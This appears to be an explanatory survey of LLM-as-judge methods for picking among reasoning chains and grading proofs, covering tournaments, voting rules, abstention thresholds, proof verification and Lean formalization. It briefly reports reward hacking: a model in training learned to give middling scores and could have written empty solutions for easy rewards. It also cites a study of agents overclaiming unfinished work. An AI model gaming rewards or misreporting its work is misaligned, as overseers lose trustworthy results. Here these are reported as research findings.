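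Among three chains for another problem, A might beat B by 9 to 4, while B beats C by 6 to 5 and C beats A by 6 to 5.

| Chain | Weight of its win | Weight of its loss | Plain win rate | Weighted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/9 | 1/9 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| B | 1/9 | 5/9 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| C | 1/9 | 1/9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Plain win rates leave a three-way tie, while the weighted ones put A clearly first. Weighting helps only if the judge is right more often when the gap is wide than when it is narrow. If the judge were confidently wrong about A, weighting would distort the ranking more than a plain count would.

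V1-Infer chooses which chains to compare in two phases. The first compares every chain with at least two others. It starts with random pairs, then pairs any chain that needs another comparison with the one closest to it in score. The second phase works like a Swiss-system chess tournament. The program sorts the chains by score and pairs each with one of the eight below it, preferring the closest score. Comparisons between chains with similar scores are the most informative, because the judge's verdict on a strong chain and a weak one is usually predictable. V1-Infer stops when the total number of comparisons reaches a set limit of one, two or three times the number of chains, so sixteen chains take at most 48.

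### How much the tournament helps

Singh and colleagues had each model judge its own solutions, either in this tournament or by rating each one separately. The table gives the tournament's advantage in percentage points, with 16 solutions per problem.

| Test | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 10.0 | 6.7 |

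HMMT has only 30 problems, so the two gains there are about three problems and two problems. The tournament also helped on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, where Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight fixes for each bug. The fix chosen by the tournament worked 33.3% of the time, compared with 28.3% for separate ratings and 26.3% for always taking the first fix. The judge saw only the bug report and the proposed changes, and couldn't run any code.

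Part of the advantage could come from extra computation, since the tournament makes up to three calls per solution and separate rating makes one. Singh and colleagues therefore also compared the methods with 64 calls each. Separate rating used them for 32 solutions and 32 ratings, and the tournament for 16 solutions and 48 comparisons. The tournament still did better on the programming tests, where Qwen3-4B averaged about 45% with it and 33% with separate ratings.

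Choosing pairs carefully seems to matter less. On LiveCodeBench v6, V1-Infer scored 76.3% and random pairing scored 72.5%, a difference of five problems out of 131.

Separate ratings did worse largely because many of them tied. On one problem, the judge gave full marks to 12 of 16 programs when only 4 were correct, and the program it chose was too slow. The paper also includes three software bugs for which only the tournament chose a correct fix. In all three, separate rating chose the first fix on the list and ranked most of the others in numerical order, which suggests that the judge gave many of them the same score.

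Comparing solutions directly can also mislead a judge. For another bug, the tournament picked a fix that changed two files and broke something else, while rating each fix separately picked a short, correct one. Singh and colleagues suggest that the longer fix looked more thorough beside the short one.

The training method described earlier, in which one model learns both to solve problems and to compare its solutions, needed two safeguards. The model earned a reward for a rating only if the rating was within 0.2 of the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. Without that condition, it learned to give everything a middling score. The researchers also left out pairs in which both solutions were wrong, because the model could otherwise write empty solutions and earn an easy reward for rating them as wrong.

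With these safeguards, the trained Qwen3-4B got better at solving as well as judging. Even without a tournament, it scored 2.7 to 8.7 points higher on three programming tests than a model trained only to solve, although half of its training attempts went to judging.

### Verdicts that change when repeated

A judge can return different verdicts on the same pair because it generates text partly at random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. Verdicts on most pairs were fairly stable, but for about a quarter of the pairs, more than 20% of the verdicts differed from the most common one.

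These figures probably overstate the randomness in judging conflicting chains. Both models are small and old, and the responses were almost equally good, with average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The order of the responses also varied between runs, so some of the changes reflect position bias. At temperature zero, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Newer judges also vary at temperature zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran each of four judges ten times on the same chatbot responses. On Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts changed between runs 0.13% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 5% to 10%. Among the comparisons where Gemini's verdict changed at least once, the rate was about 40%, which implies that these were roughly one comparison in eight.

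Gemini's list of the top models was the same in all ten runs, because random changes largely cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. This averaging doesn't help a system that has to settle a single conflict.

Some judging tasks produce steadier verdicts. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether AI agents had admitted to leaving work unfinished. It judged each of 774 cases eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of the cases. A single verdict matched the most common verdict for its case 97.7% of the time.

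Taking the most common of several verdicts reduces random variation, but if the judge is wrong more often than right, it makes the final verdict more likely to be wrong. Suppose a judge picks the right chain 60% of the time in one conflict and 40% in another, with independent errors between runs. As the number of runs grows, the majority verdict becomes more likely to be right in the first conflict and wrong in the second.

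| Verdicts | First conflict: right (%) | Second conflict: right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 5 | 68 | 32 |
| 11 | 75 | 25 |

Average accuracy over the two conflicts stays at 50% no matter how many times we run the judge. Repeated runs help only if the conflicts where the judge tends to pick the correct chain outnumber those where it tends to pick the wrong one.

Yagubyan estimates that 11 verdicts are enough to match the most common of 50 verdicts 95% of the time on average, although for the less stable half of the pairs even 50 were too few. This measures agreement with the judge's own most common verdict, which may be wrong.

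*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests how much repeated judging improves the final choice. For each of a set of hard programming problems, a model wrote eight programs and returned the one it had accepted most often. Judging each program eight times instead of once raised accuracy from about 43% to 48%. A judge that always recognized a correct program would have reached 54%, so repetition achieved less than half of the possible gain. The researchers conclude that the main limit was the judge's ability, not the number of verdicts.

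The same team also used rejections as feedback. If any of the eight verdicts rejected a program, the model read one of the rejections and revised the program. Up to 16 rounds of revision raised accuracy from about 34% to 55%, and running 16 such attempts in parallel raised it to 61%. When two programs had the same number of acceptances, the system returned the earlier one, because a mistaken rejection can lead a model to spoil a correct program.

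Taking the majority of verdicts also treats a 5–4 split like a 9–0 one. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) fits a better rule to a small set of pairs with known answers. The rule uses the number of verdicts for each side and the number of ties to estimate how likely each outcome is, then returns the outcome with the smallest expected error. A mistake about whether there is a tie counts as an error of 1, and picking the wrong side counts as 2.

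The table gives the average error of Gemini 2.5 Flash's combined verdicts on the mathematics questions in RewardBench 2.

| Rule | 4 verdicts | 12 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of verdicts | 0.360 | 0.384 |
| Fitted rule | 0.306 | 0.285 |

Extra verdicts helped only under the fitted rule. Some of that rule's advantage probably comes from being fitted to how often a tie is correct in these data, so a developer would need to refit it for each task.

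How often a model calls a tie depends heavily on the prompt. With three similar prompts, Gemini called a tie on 12%, 21% and 38% of translation pairs that people had rated as equal. Allowing ties can also reduce position bias. Gemini picked the first translation 57% of the time when it had to choose, and 53% of the time when it could call a tie, not counting the ties.

Using several different judges instead of repeating one can still leave the shared errors described earlier. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models repeated 86% of another judge's confident mistakes, compared with the 48% expected if their errors had been independent.

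### When a verdict should overturn the majority

A judge that is right 80% of the time should not always overrule a majority vote. Suppose that a conflict involves two answers, one of them right, and that the majority answer is right with probability q. If the judge sides with the minority, the earlier rule for updating odds becomes

odds that the minority is right = (1 − q) / q × (m / f)

Here m is how often the judge sides with the minority when the minority is right, and f is how often it does so when the majority is right. For a judge that is 80% accurate in both cases, m / f is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If majorities are right 70% of the time, a minority answer the judge sides with has odds of 3/7 × 4, or 12 to 7, of being right, which is a 63% chance. If majorities are right 90% of the time, the chance is only 31%, so the system should keep the majority answer.

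In this simple case, overturning the majority helps only if the judge is right more often than the majority. Real judges can fall well short of that. For the ordinary judge in the AgentAuditor tests on GSM8K, m / f was only about 0.6, calculated from the rates given earlier, so a verdict against the majority was a reason to trust the majority more.

A developer can estimate m and f on problems with known answers, preferably separately for narrow and wide majorities, because a vote of 9 to 7 is weaker evidence than one of 15 to 1.

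### Requiring evidence

Another way to limit a judge is to let it overrule the majority only when it has evidence from outside the chains. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) tested such a rule on GSM8K and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Models with 3 billion parameters wrote four chains per question, and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 judged them.

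For HotpotQA, an answer counts as supported if it appears word for word in the documents supplied with the question. The rule works as follows:

1. If the documents support the majority answer, return it.
2. If they support only the judge's choice, return that.
3. If they support neither, derive a new answer and return it if the documents support it.
4. Otherwise, return the majority answer.

On GSM8K, which has no documents to consult, the model derives its own numerical answer along with a consistency check. The system returns this answer if a program can read it, and otherwise returns the majority answer.

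The table shows the percentage of questions each method answered correctly. The last column shows results from a separate test that the researchers ran once, after they had settled on the rule.

| Method | GSM8K (500 questions) | HotpotQA (300) | HotpotQA, separate test (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chain | 55.4 | 15.3 | 13.3 |
| Majority vote | 55.8 | 15.3 | 20.0 |
| Judge alone | 56.8 | 15.7 | 10.0 |
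| Evidence rule | 58.2 | 17.3 | 26.7 |

When the judge could choose freely, it barely beat the majority vote on the two larger sets and scored 10 points below it on the small one. The evidence rule scored highest on all three. On the small set, it kept the majority answer for 22 questions and replaced it for 8. Two of the replacements corrected a wrong answer, and none changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

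The 10-point deficit amounts to three questions, since the judge got 3 of the 30 right and the vote got 6. Even on GSM8K, the rule's lead of 1.4 points over the judge alone could be due to chance. The judge was also weak. It was a small model, and the researchers had turned off its extended reasoning, which helped judges most in the experiments described earlier. These results therefore give little evidence of what a strong reasoning model would do with the same freedom.

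Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement entirely to the limit on what the judge may overrule, but their rule can also return a new answer, which the other methods can't. Four of the rule's eight replacements in the small test were new answers. On GSM8K, the rule doesn't restrict the judge, because a freshly derived answer replaces the majority's whenever a program can read it. That result is better evidence for solving the problem again than for limiting what the judge may overrule.

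The principle is still sensible. Under the HotpotQA rule, a judge can replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one only if the documents contain the wrong answer and lack the correct one. This protection depends on how support is tested, and a word-for-word match is a crude test. In the paper's example, a chain states that Dubai is the capital of Qatar, and any document that mentions Dubai would count as support for that answer. The test also rejects a correct answer that is worded differently from the documents.

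For mathematics, a calculation can serve as the evidence. In the car problem, a program can confirm that 40 km/h gives the right total time for the trip and 45 km/h doesn't. That would justify returning 40 km/h even if fifteen of sixteen chains had averaged the speeds.

### Combining votes with verdicts

Often no such check is available, and relying only on verdicts becomes riskier as the number of chains grows, because each additional wrong chain is another one the judge might accept. If a judge gives full marks to 1% of wrong chains, independently, the chance that at least one gets full marks is about 10% with 10 wrong chains and 87% with 200. The votes offer some protection, because a wrong answer that gets full marks once may have only one chain supporting it.

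Yao, Gastpar and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Consistency*, add the two kinds of evidence together. In the simpler of their two versions, the score of an answer a is

score(a) = μ Σ_i h_i + Σ_b P(a beats b)

The first sum runs over the chains that end in a, and h_i is the judge's separate rating of chain i, from 0 to 1. By itself, this sum is a weighted vote. The second sum runs over the other answers b, and P(a beats b) is the average probability the judge gives to a chain for a being better than a chain for b. The constant μ sets the balance between the two. (The full formula also compares chains that share an answer, which adds about the same amount to every score.)

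Suppose three chains for the car problem answer 45 km/h, with ratings of 0.4 each, and one answers 40, with a rating of 0.9. The weighted vote favours 45 by 1.2 to 0.9. If the judge gives the chain for 40 an 80% chance of being the better one in a direct comparison and μ is 0.5, the scores are

45 km/h: 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.2 = 0.80

40 km/h: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.25

The verdict overturns this majority. If twelve chains had answered 45 with the same ratings, that answer would have scored 2.6 and won. A larger majority is therefore harder to overturn, as it should be, but the formula counts twelve copies of one mistake the same way as twelve independent chains.

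The paper includes a contest problem on which several simpler methods fail. Six models answered 2, 254, 128, 128, 0 and 4, and the correct answer is 254. Majority vote returns 128. When the chains are rated separately, the one that answers 0 scores highest. In a knockout, 254 loses narrowly to 128 in the second round, and 2 wins overall. The combined rule returns 254 because that chain does well across all the comparisons.

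Yao and colleagues then tested the methods on the AIME 2025 contest, starting with chains from the weakest models in a public collection and gradually adding chains from stronger models. The table shows the percentage of problems each method got right. The pairwise column uses only verdicts, which a Bradley–Terry model turns into a ranking, and the last column uses the paper's main version of the combined rule.

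| Number of models | Single chain | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Pairwise verdicts only | Votes and verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.0 | 29.5 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10 | 26.9 | 43.0 | 51.6 | 60.0 | 59.7 |
| 15 | 34.3 | 54.7 | 68.7 | 76.3 | 76.0 |
| 20 | 40.9 | 71.5 | 77.7 | 70.7 | 82.3 |
| 30 | 52.1 | 83.3 | 88.2 | 60.7 | 90.0 |

Pairwise verdicts helped most when the solvers were weak and the majority was often wrong. With 30 models, using only those verdicts was far worse than counting answers. This is probably because a larger pool contains more rare wrong answers, and a ranking that ignores how many models gave each answer treats them the same as the most common one. The rule that combined verdicts with counts did about as well as the better of the two methods at every pool size, and better than both with 20 or 30 models.

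The same decline appeared on the November 2025 HMMT contest. As the share of available chains used rose from 10% to 50%, the pairwise ranking fell from 83.7% to 68.0%, while majority vote stayed above 93%.

Most of the combined rule's advantage disappears when the weighted vote is already good. With chains from the whole range of models, the combined rule's scores on four contests ranged from 0.8 points below the weighted vote to 2.7 points above it. On the 20 hardest questions it led by 2.5 to 4 points, or less than one question. The largest test had 800 questions about the output of short programs. With 24 chains from one model, majority vote scored 76.4%, the weighted vote 78.1% and the combined rule 80.5%.

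The number of extra model calls can be small because only chains with different answers need comparing. If 100 chains give five different answers, one comparison for each pair of answers takes 10 calls, whereas comparing every pair of chains would take 4,950. In tests on difficult contest problems, comparing only the four most common answers gave much of the benefit.

### Declining to answer

If neither the votes nor the verdicts clearly favour an answer, the system can return no answer and pass the problem to a person or a stronger solver. *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) bases that decision on the leading answer's share of the weighted vote. In the car example, 45 km/h has 1.2 of the total weight of 2.1, or 57%, so a system with a 60% threshold would decline to answer.

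They choose the threshold using problems with known answers. If n is the number of these problems and α is the highest acceptable rate of wrong answers, the threshold is the lowest one at which

share of problems answered wrongly ≤ α − (1 − α) / n

With 200 problems and α at 10%, the right side is 9.55%, so the system may get at most 19 of the 200 wrong. The chance of a wrong answer to a new problem is then at most 10%, if new problems resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

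This guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all problems, including those the system declines to answer. A system that answers 20% of problems and gets half of those wrong therefore meets a 10% limit, as does a system that never answers.

The threshold makes the remaining answers more accurate only if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Suppose the leading answer is right 82% of the time, and the threshold keeps 97% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Then 88% of the remaining answers are right. If it kept 97% of both, accuracy would stay at 82%. On HotpotQA, the vote shares of right and wrong answers were so similar that declining to answer brought little improvement.

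Gu and colleagues report 90.1% accuracy on GSM8K when the system declined fewer than 5% of the problems, compared with 82% for majority vote. The weighting must have replaced some wrong majority answers with right ones, because declining alone would have raised the vote's accuracy to at most about 86%, even if the vote had got every declined problem wrong. Weights from a trained scoring model or a judge worked better than weights based on the solver's own token probabilities.

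A threshold on vote share also can't catch an error that every chain makes. If all sixteen chains average the two speeds, 45 km/h has 100% of the vote and the system answers with full confidence.

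## Judging full proofs, where no final answer can be matched

Many mathematics problems ask for a proof instead of an answer. Every attempted proof of a statement ends with that statement. Taking a majority vote on the conclusions or comparing them with the judge's own answer therefore can't show which proofs are valid, so the judge has to assess the arguments themselves.

The car problem can be turned into a proof problem, where the task is to prove that a car driving out at speed a and back over the same road at speed b averages at most (a + b) / 2. One attempt derives the average speed, 2ab / (a + b), and shows that (a + b) / 2 exceeds it by (a − b)² / (2(a + b)), which is never negative. Another attempt calculates the average for two pairs of speeds, getting 40 km/h for 30 and 60 (below 45) and 32 km/h for 20 and 80 (below 50), and concludes that the claim always holds. Both attempts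 reach a true conclusion, but the second doesn't prove it because it checks only two examples.

Errors in longer proofs are harder to see. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one false claim in the middle can make the whole argument fail even though each later step is valid by itself. The judge also has to decide how much a flaw matters, and people disagree about that. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), pairs of human graders marked proofs for 11 graduate problems in graph theory, and their agreement ranged from a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 to 0.83. A judge's agreement with human graders therefore depends partly on which graders it is compared with.

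### Grading with a reference solution

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested whether cheap models can grade proofs as well as expensive ones. The proofs came from IMO-GradingBench, which contains 1,000 attempts at 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had graded each attempt from 0 to 7. The judge was given the problem, a reference solution and the attempt, but not the problem's marking scheme. It could give a grade of 0, 1, 6 or 7, and a grade of 6 or more counted as a pass.

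The table gives results for 200 of the proofs.

| Judge | Agrees with the human pass or fail (%) | Cohen's kappa | Cost of 200 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5 | 0.716 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0 | 0.664 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5 | 0.680 | $32.45 |
| Majority of the three cheap models | 85.5 | 0.673 | $1.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0 | 0.655 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5 | 0.568 | $0.71 |
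| Failing every proof | 71.5 | 0 | $0 |

The two best cheap models did no worse than Claude or Gemini, within a margin of five points. But the test can't rank the top models. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement ranged from 83% to 88% over four runs on the same 200 proofs, and on all 1,000 proofs it fell behind DeepSeek, scoring 84.2% against DeepSeek's 87.3%.

Grayzel then compared ways of combining the three cheap judges on the full benchmark of 1,000 proofs, 341 of which people had passed. In the table, a valid proof is one that people passed. The figures for flawed proofs can be calculated from the other figures.

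| Rule | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs accepted (%) | Accepted proofs that are valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 81.2 | 10 | 81.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 88.9 | 18 | 71.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B alone | 95.3 | 28 | 64.0 |
| At least two of the three accept | 91.2 | 16 | 74.4 |
| All three accept | 77.7 | 7 | 85.5 |

Requiring all three judges to agree gave the highest precision (the share of accepted proofs that are valid), but it rejected more than a fifth of the valid proofs, and about one in seven of the accepted proofs was still flawed. If the judges' errors had been independent, all three would have accepted only about 3 of the 659 flawed proofs. They accepted 45, an example of the shared errors described earlier.

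People had given 32 of those 45 proofs a 4 or 5, grades the judges weren't allowed to use, so a judge that thought a proof largely right but incomplete had to choose between 1 and 6. When GPT-5.5 regraded 25 of the 45 without seeing any of the earlier grades, it agreed with the cheap judges on 10. Its explanations often depended on a single technical question, such as whether an Olympiad solution may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The one-in-seven figure therefore partly reflects how strictly graders define a complete proof.

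The trade-off between the two rules also appeared on ProofBench, a separate set of 435 proofs with expert grades. Requiring unanimity raised precision from 78.6% to 88.7% and lowered the true acceptance rate from 81.9% to 58.5%. But the ranking of the judges reversed, with Gemma going from the lowest kappa of the three to the highest and DeepSeek from the highest to the lowest. A developer can expect unanimity to make a panel stricter, but shouldn't choose a judge because it came first on someone else's benchmark.

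### What the judge loses without a reference

A research problem has no official solution to give the judge. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested judging without reference solutions on IMO-GradingBench, ProofBench and a third set of Olympiad proofs. Here the smaller models were less accurate, with balanced accuracy ranging from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the four smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the two frontier models, but the two groups' rates of rejecting valid proofs differed by only 1.1 points. The smaller models were also up to 25% less likely to give the same verdict three times in a row.

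Naik and colleagues read some of the judgments that wrongly accepted a proof and found two kinds of error, which the larger models also made. Sometimes the judge repeated the faulty step word for word and approved it. Sometimes it identified a missing argument, supplied one, and credited the proof with it. A judge that can do the algebra for the car problem could make the second error on the attempt that only checks two examples.

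A reference solution makes both habits less likely because it shows the judge one valid argument and how much work each part takes. If a case takes a page in the reference but is dismissed in half a sentence in the attempt, the gap is easy to notice. Without a reference, the judge has to work out which parts are hard, which is close to solving the problem.

The contrast between these two studies doesn't prove this, because they differ in much else. Naik and colleagues used other models and prompts, mostly required 7 points out of 7 for a pass, and reported balanced accuracy instead of raw agreement. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, made a more direct comparison. Fourteen models graded the same 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, once with a reference solution and marking scheme and once with neither. The study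 measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more:

weighted κ = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij, with w_ij = (i − j)² / 49

O_ij is how often one grader gives i points and the other gives j, and E_ij is how often that would happen by chance. A one-point disagreement has a weight of 1/49, and a disagreement between scores of 0 and 7 has a weight of 1.

Two human experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70 even with the extra material, and the best reached 0.53 without it. On average the material improved results by only 0.06, partly because some smaller models did better without it. They couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up. The smallest Qwen3 judge had similarly gained nothing from a reference answer. The test probably also overstates how much a reference solution helps, because Ospanov and colleagues made the faulty solutions by planting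 errors in the official ones. A judge with the official solution could almost compare the two line by line, which would be harder with a proof that takes a different route.

Better prompts can recover part of the loss. Naik and colleagues had a coding agent, Claude Code, search for prompts that would make GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. The strictest single prompt caught 108, and twelve prompts together caught 137. One of the twelve makes use of the second bad habit by having the judge repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial. Strict prompts also reject valid proofs, up to 37.3% of them. The final method therefore makes twelve calls with eight different prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight calls judge it valid. On ProofBench, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%.

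Requiring unanimity would make little sense for such a panel, because several of its judges are designed to be harsh. It suits judges that are each too lenient.

### University mathematics and research

Olympiad problems need only school mathematics, but *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts marked the proofs, separating fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from slips that a small correction would fix. The model judges saw no reference. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the factor by which a judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is valid.

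| Judge | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs accepted (%) | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9 | 26.7 | × 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 29.4 | × 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 51.0 | × 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 62.1 | × 1.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2 | 61.3 | × 1.6 |

These are poor results for frontier models. In Grayzel's test, where the mathematics was easier and the model had a reference, an acceptance from GPT-OSS-120B multiplied the odds that a proof was correct by almost 5. The proofs here are harder to judge than average, because Kong and colleagues kept those on which a model's repeated verdicts disagreed. Even so, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted more than three in five of the flawed proofs, so its approval was very weak evidence that a proof was correct.

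GPT-5.5 was stricter, sometimes for bad reasons. Of the 95 valid proofs it rejected in the error analysis, it rejected 94 because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as a mistake. It rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but only 55.1% with an explanation that matched the experts' account of what was wrong, so about a quarter of its correct rejections lacked a sound reason.

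On 31 doctoral-level problems, models that wrote better proofs also rejected more flawed proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78), but they were hardly any better at judging overall (0.21).

Kong and colleagues got better results by training a 35-billion-parameter model for the task, using expert annotations and rewarding it for its explanations as well as its verdicts. They ran the trained judge eight times on each proof and counted the proof as accepted only if every run accepted it. Under this rule, the judge accepted 79.4% of valid proofs and 15.0% of flawed ones. On the same proofs, GPT-5.5 accepted 63.2% of the valid ones and 20.0% of the flawed ones, but the comparison covered only 94 proofs.

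The newest results concern research itself, where most attempts fail and discarding a valid proof could mean losing a discovery. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore cap the share of valid proofs a judge may reject, and then try to reject as many flawed ones as possible. Their system, OSVerify, splits the work between two roles:

1. A proposer reads the whole proof, then its halves and quarters, and lists everything that might be wrong. It always has the full text in view.
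2. A validator takes one suspected error at a time and decides whether it is real and, if so, whether it invalidates the proof. It gives 16 verdicts on each.

The system scores a proof by the share of verdicts that call its worst suspected error fatal, and rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold. The idea is that checking a specific objection is easier than finding one.

The hardest test used attempts at First Proof, a set of research questions written by mathematicians. With at most 5% of valid proofs rejected, GPT-OSS-120B rejected 35.9% of the flawed ones when it judged each whole proof repeatedly. OSVerify rejected 58.0% with the same model, and 62.3% after its validator was trained. These figures are a little optimistic because the researchers set the thresholds on the same proofs they tested. They also deliberately chose weak models, to imitate problems beyond a judge's ability.

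The benefit is easiest to see in the reading left for human experts. If a share p of the attempts is valid, and the judge accepts a share t of the valid ones and f of the flawed ones, then

proofs to read for each valid one found = 1 + ((1 − p) / p) × (f / t)

If one attempt in 20 is valid, an expert without a judge reads 20 proofs for each valid one. Judging each whole proof repeatedly cuts that to about 14, and OSVerify cuts it to about 9. Both savings are useful, but even with OSVerify, eight of the nine proofs the expert reads would still be wrong.

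Some reports from theoretical computer science are more encouraging. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) reports that its automated verifier was more than 90% accurate against expert judgments on proofs drawn from research papers. For *TCSAlgBench* (2026), one of the researchers read ten proofs that the model judge had accepted and found all ten correct. That sample is small, though. If a fifth of the judge's acceptances were wrong, a sample of ten would still contain no incorrect proofs about 11% of the time.

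### Checking published mathematics

By autumn 2026 many mathematicians were running their own papers through a model before posting them. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes the practice in *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), published on Proofs and Prompts, a blog written by mathematicians. Gehrunger and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, a public archive of unrefereed work, and search for counterexamples to them. They then had each counterexample verified and sorted by severity.

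| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 (%) | 137 papers, August and September 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.67 | 60.58 |
| A gap in the literal wording, with a clear intended meaning | 27.9 | 21.9 |
| An error with a simple repair | 30.49 | 16.06 |
| A central claim that needs reworking | 5.95 | 1.46 |

Gehrunger thinks the most likely reason for the drop is that authors had already run such a check and fixed what it found. Another possibility is that newer papers are partly written by AI, and that models have more trouble finding errors in arguments written by a model. The second explanation is much less reassuring, and the table is consistent with both. The fall in serious errors is also based on few papers. The last figure is 2 out of 137, and at the earlier rate it would have been about 8.

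A search for counterexamples can catch false theorems but not flawed proofs of true ones, so these rates are weak evidence of how many proofs have gaps. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) gives an example from one of his own papers. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found a mistake that a co-author had also noticed in the proof of Theorem 17, but the theorem still seems to hold.

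Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and the mistakes were real in all five. Each flag was quick to confirm because it pointed to a particular lemma or case, whereas certifying a whole paper could take weeks. Flags are therefore valuable even when the model's general verdicts are poor.

Confirmed flags don't show how much the model missed, as he acknowledges. Suppose he checked 40 papers. He would have seen the same results whether those five were the only ones with mistakes or 20 had mistakes and the model missed three-quarters of them. Measuring the misses requires papers whose errors are already known, and on the proofs that experts had marked for Kong and colleagues, the judges missed many errors.

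The case studies by Nie and colleagues have the same limit. Using frontier models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main results survived correction. OSVerify also found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. People had missed it, and so had twelve rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro. This is impressive, but after twelve rounds had missed the mistake, a thirteenth that found nothing would have been weak evidence that the proof was sound.

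### What a proof assistant settles

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, far more than experts could read quickly. It withdrew three for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By October 10 another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, call normal for mathematics at this level. They also report that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean.

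Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people or models write theorems and proofs that a computer can check. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms or from results it has already checked. Confident wording and length don't affect the result, and Lean shares no training data with the solver. It would reject the attempt that tests two pairs of speeds. Lean's acceptance is far better evidence that a proof establishes the formal statement than any model's verdict is.

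A formal proof that passes a checker may still not prove the statement the mathematician had in mind. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (such as all the numbers from 0 to 1, endpoints included) attains its maximum. One faulty translation omits the condition that the set isn't empty, which makes the statement false, because an empty set has no point where a maximum could occur. Another swaps the phrases "there is a point" and "for every point". In the original theorem, there is a single point where the function is at least as large as at every other point. After the swap, a different point can be chosen for each one, so the statement is trivially true because we can always choose the point itself.

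The second mistake is more dangerous. Nobody can prove a false statement in Lean, so someone will probably notice the missing condition when the proof fails. But the trivial statement has a one-line proof that Lean accepts, and a reader who sees only the certificate could believe that it covers the real theorem.

Experts make such mistakes too. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal into Lean by hand, then reviewed every translation. Audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In another 7 cases, the translation was fine but the published theorem was false as written because it lacked a condition, usually a trivial one. A larger collection, FormalConjectures, had needed 511 corrections for 3,604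 statements by October 2026.

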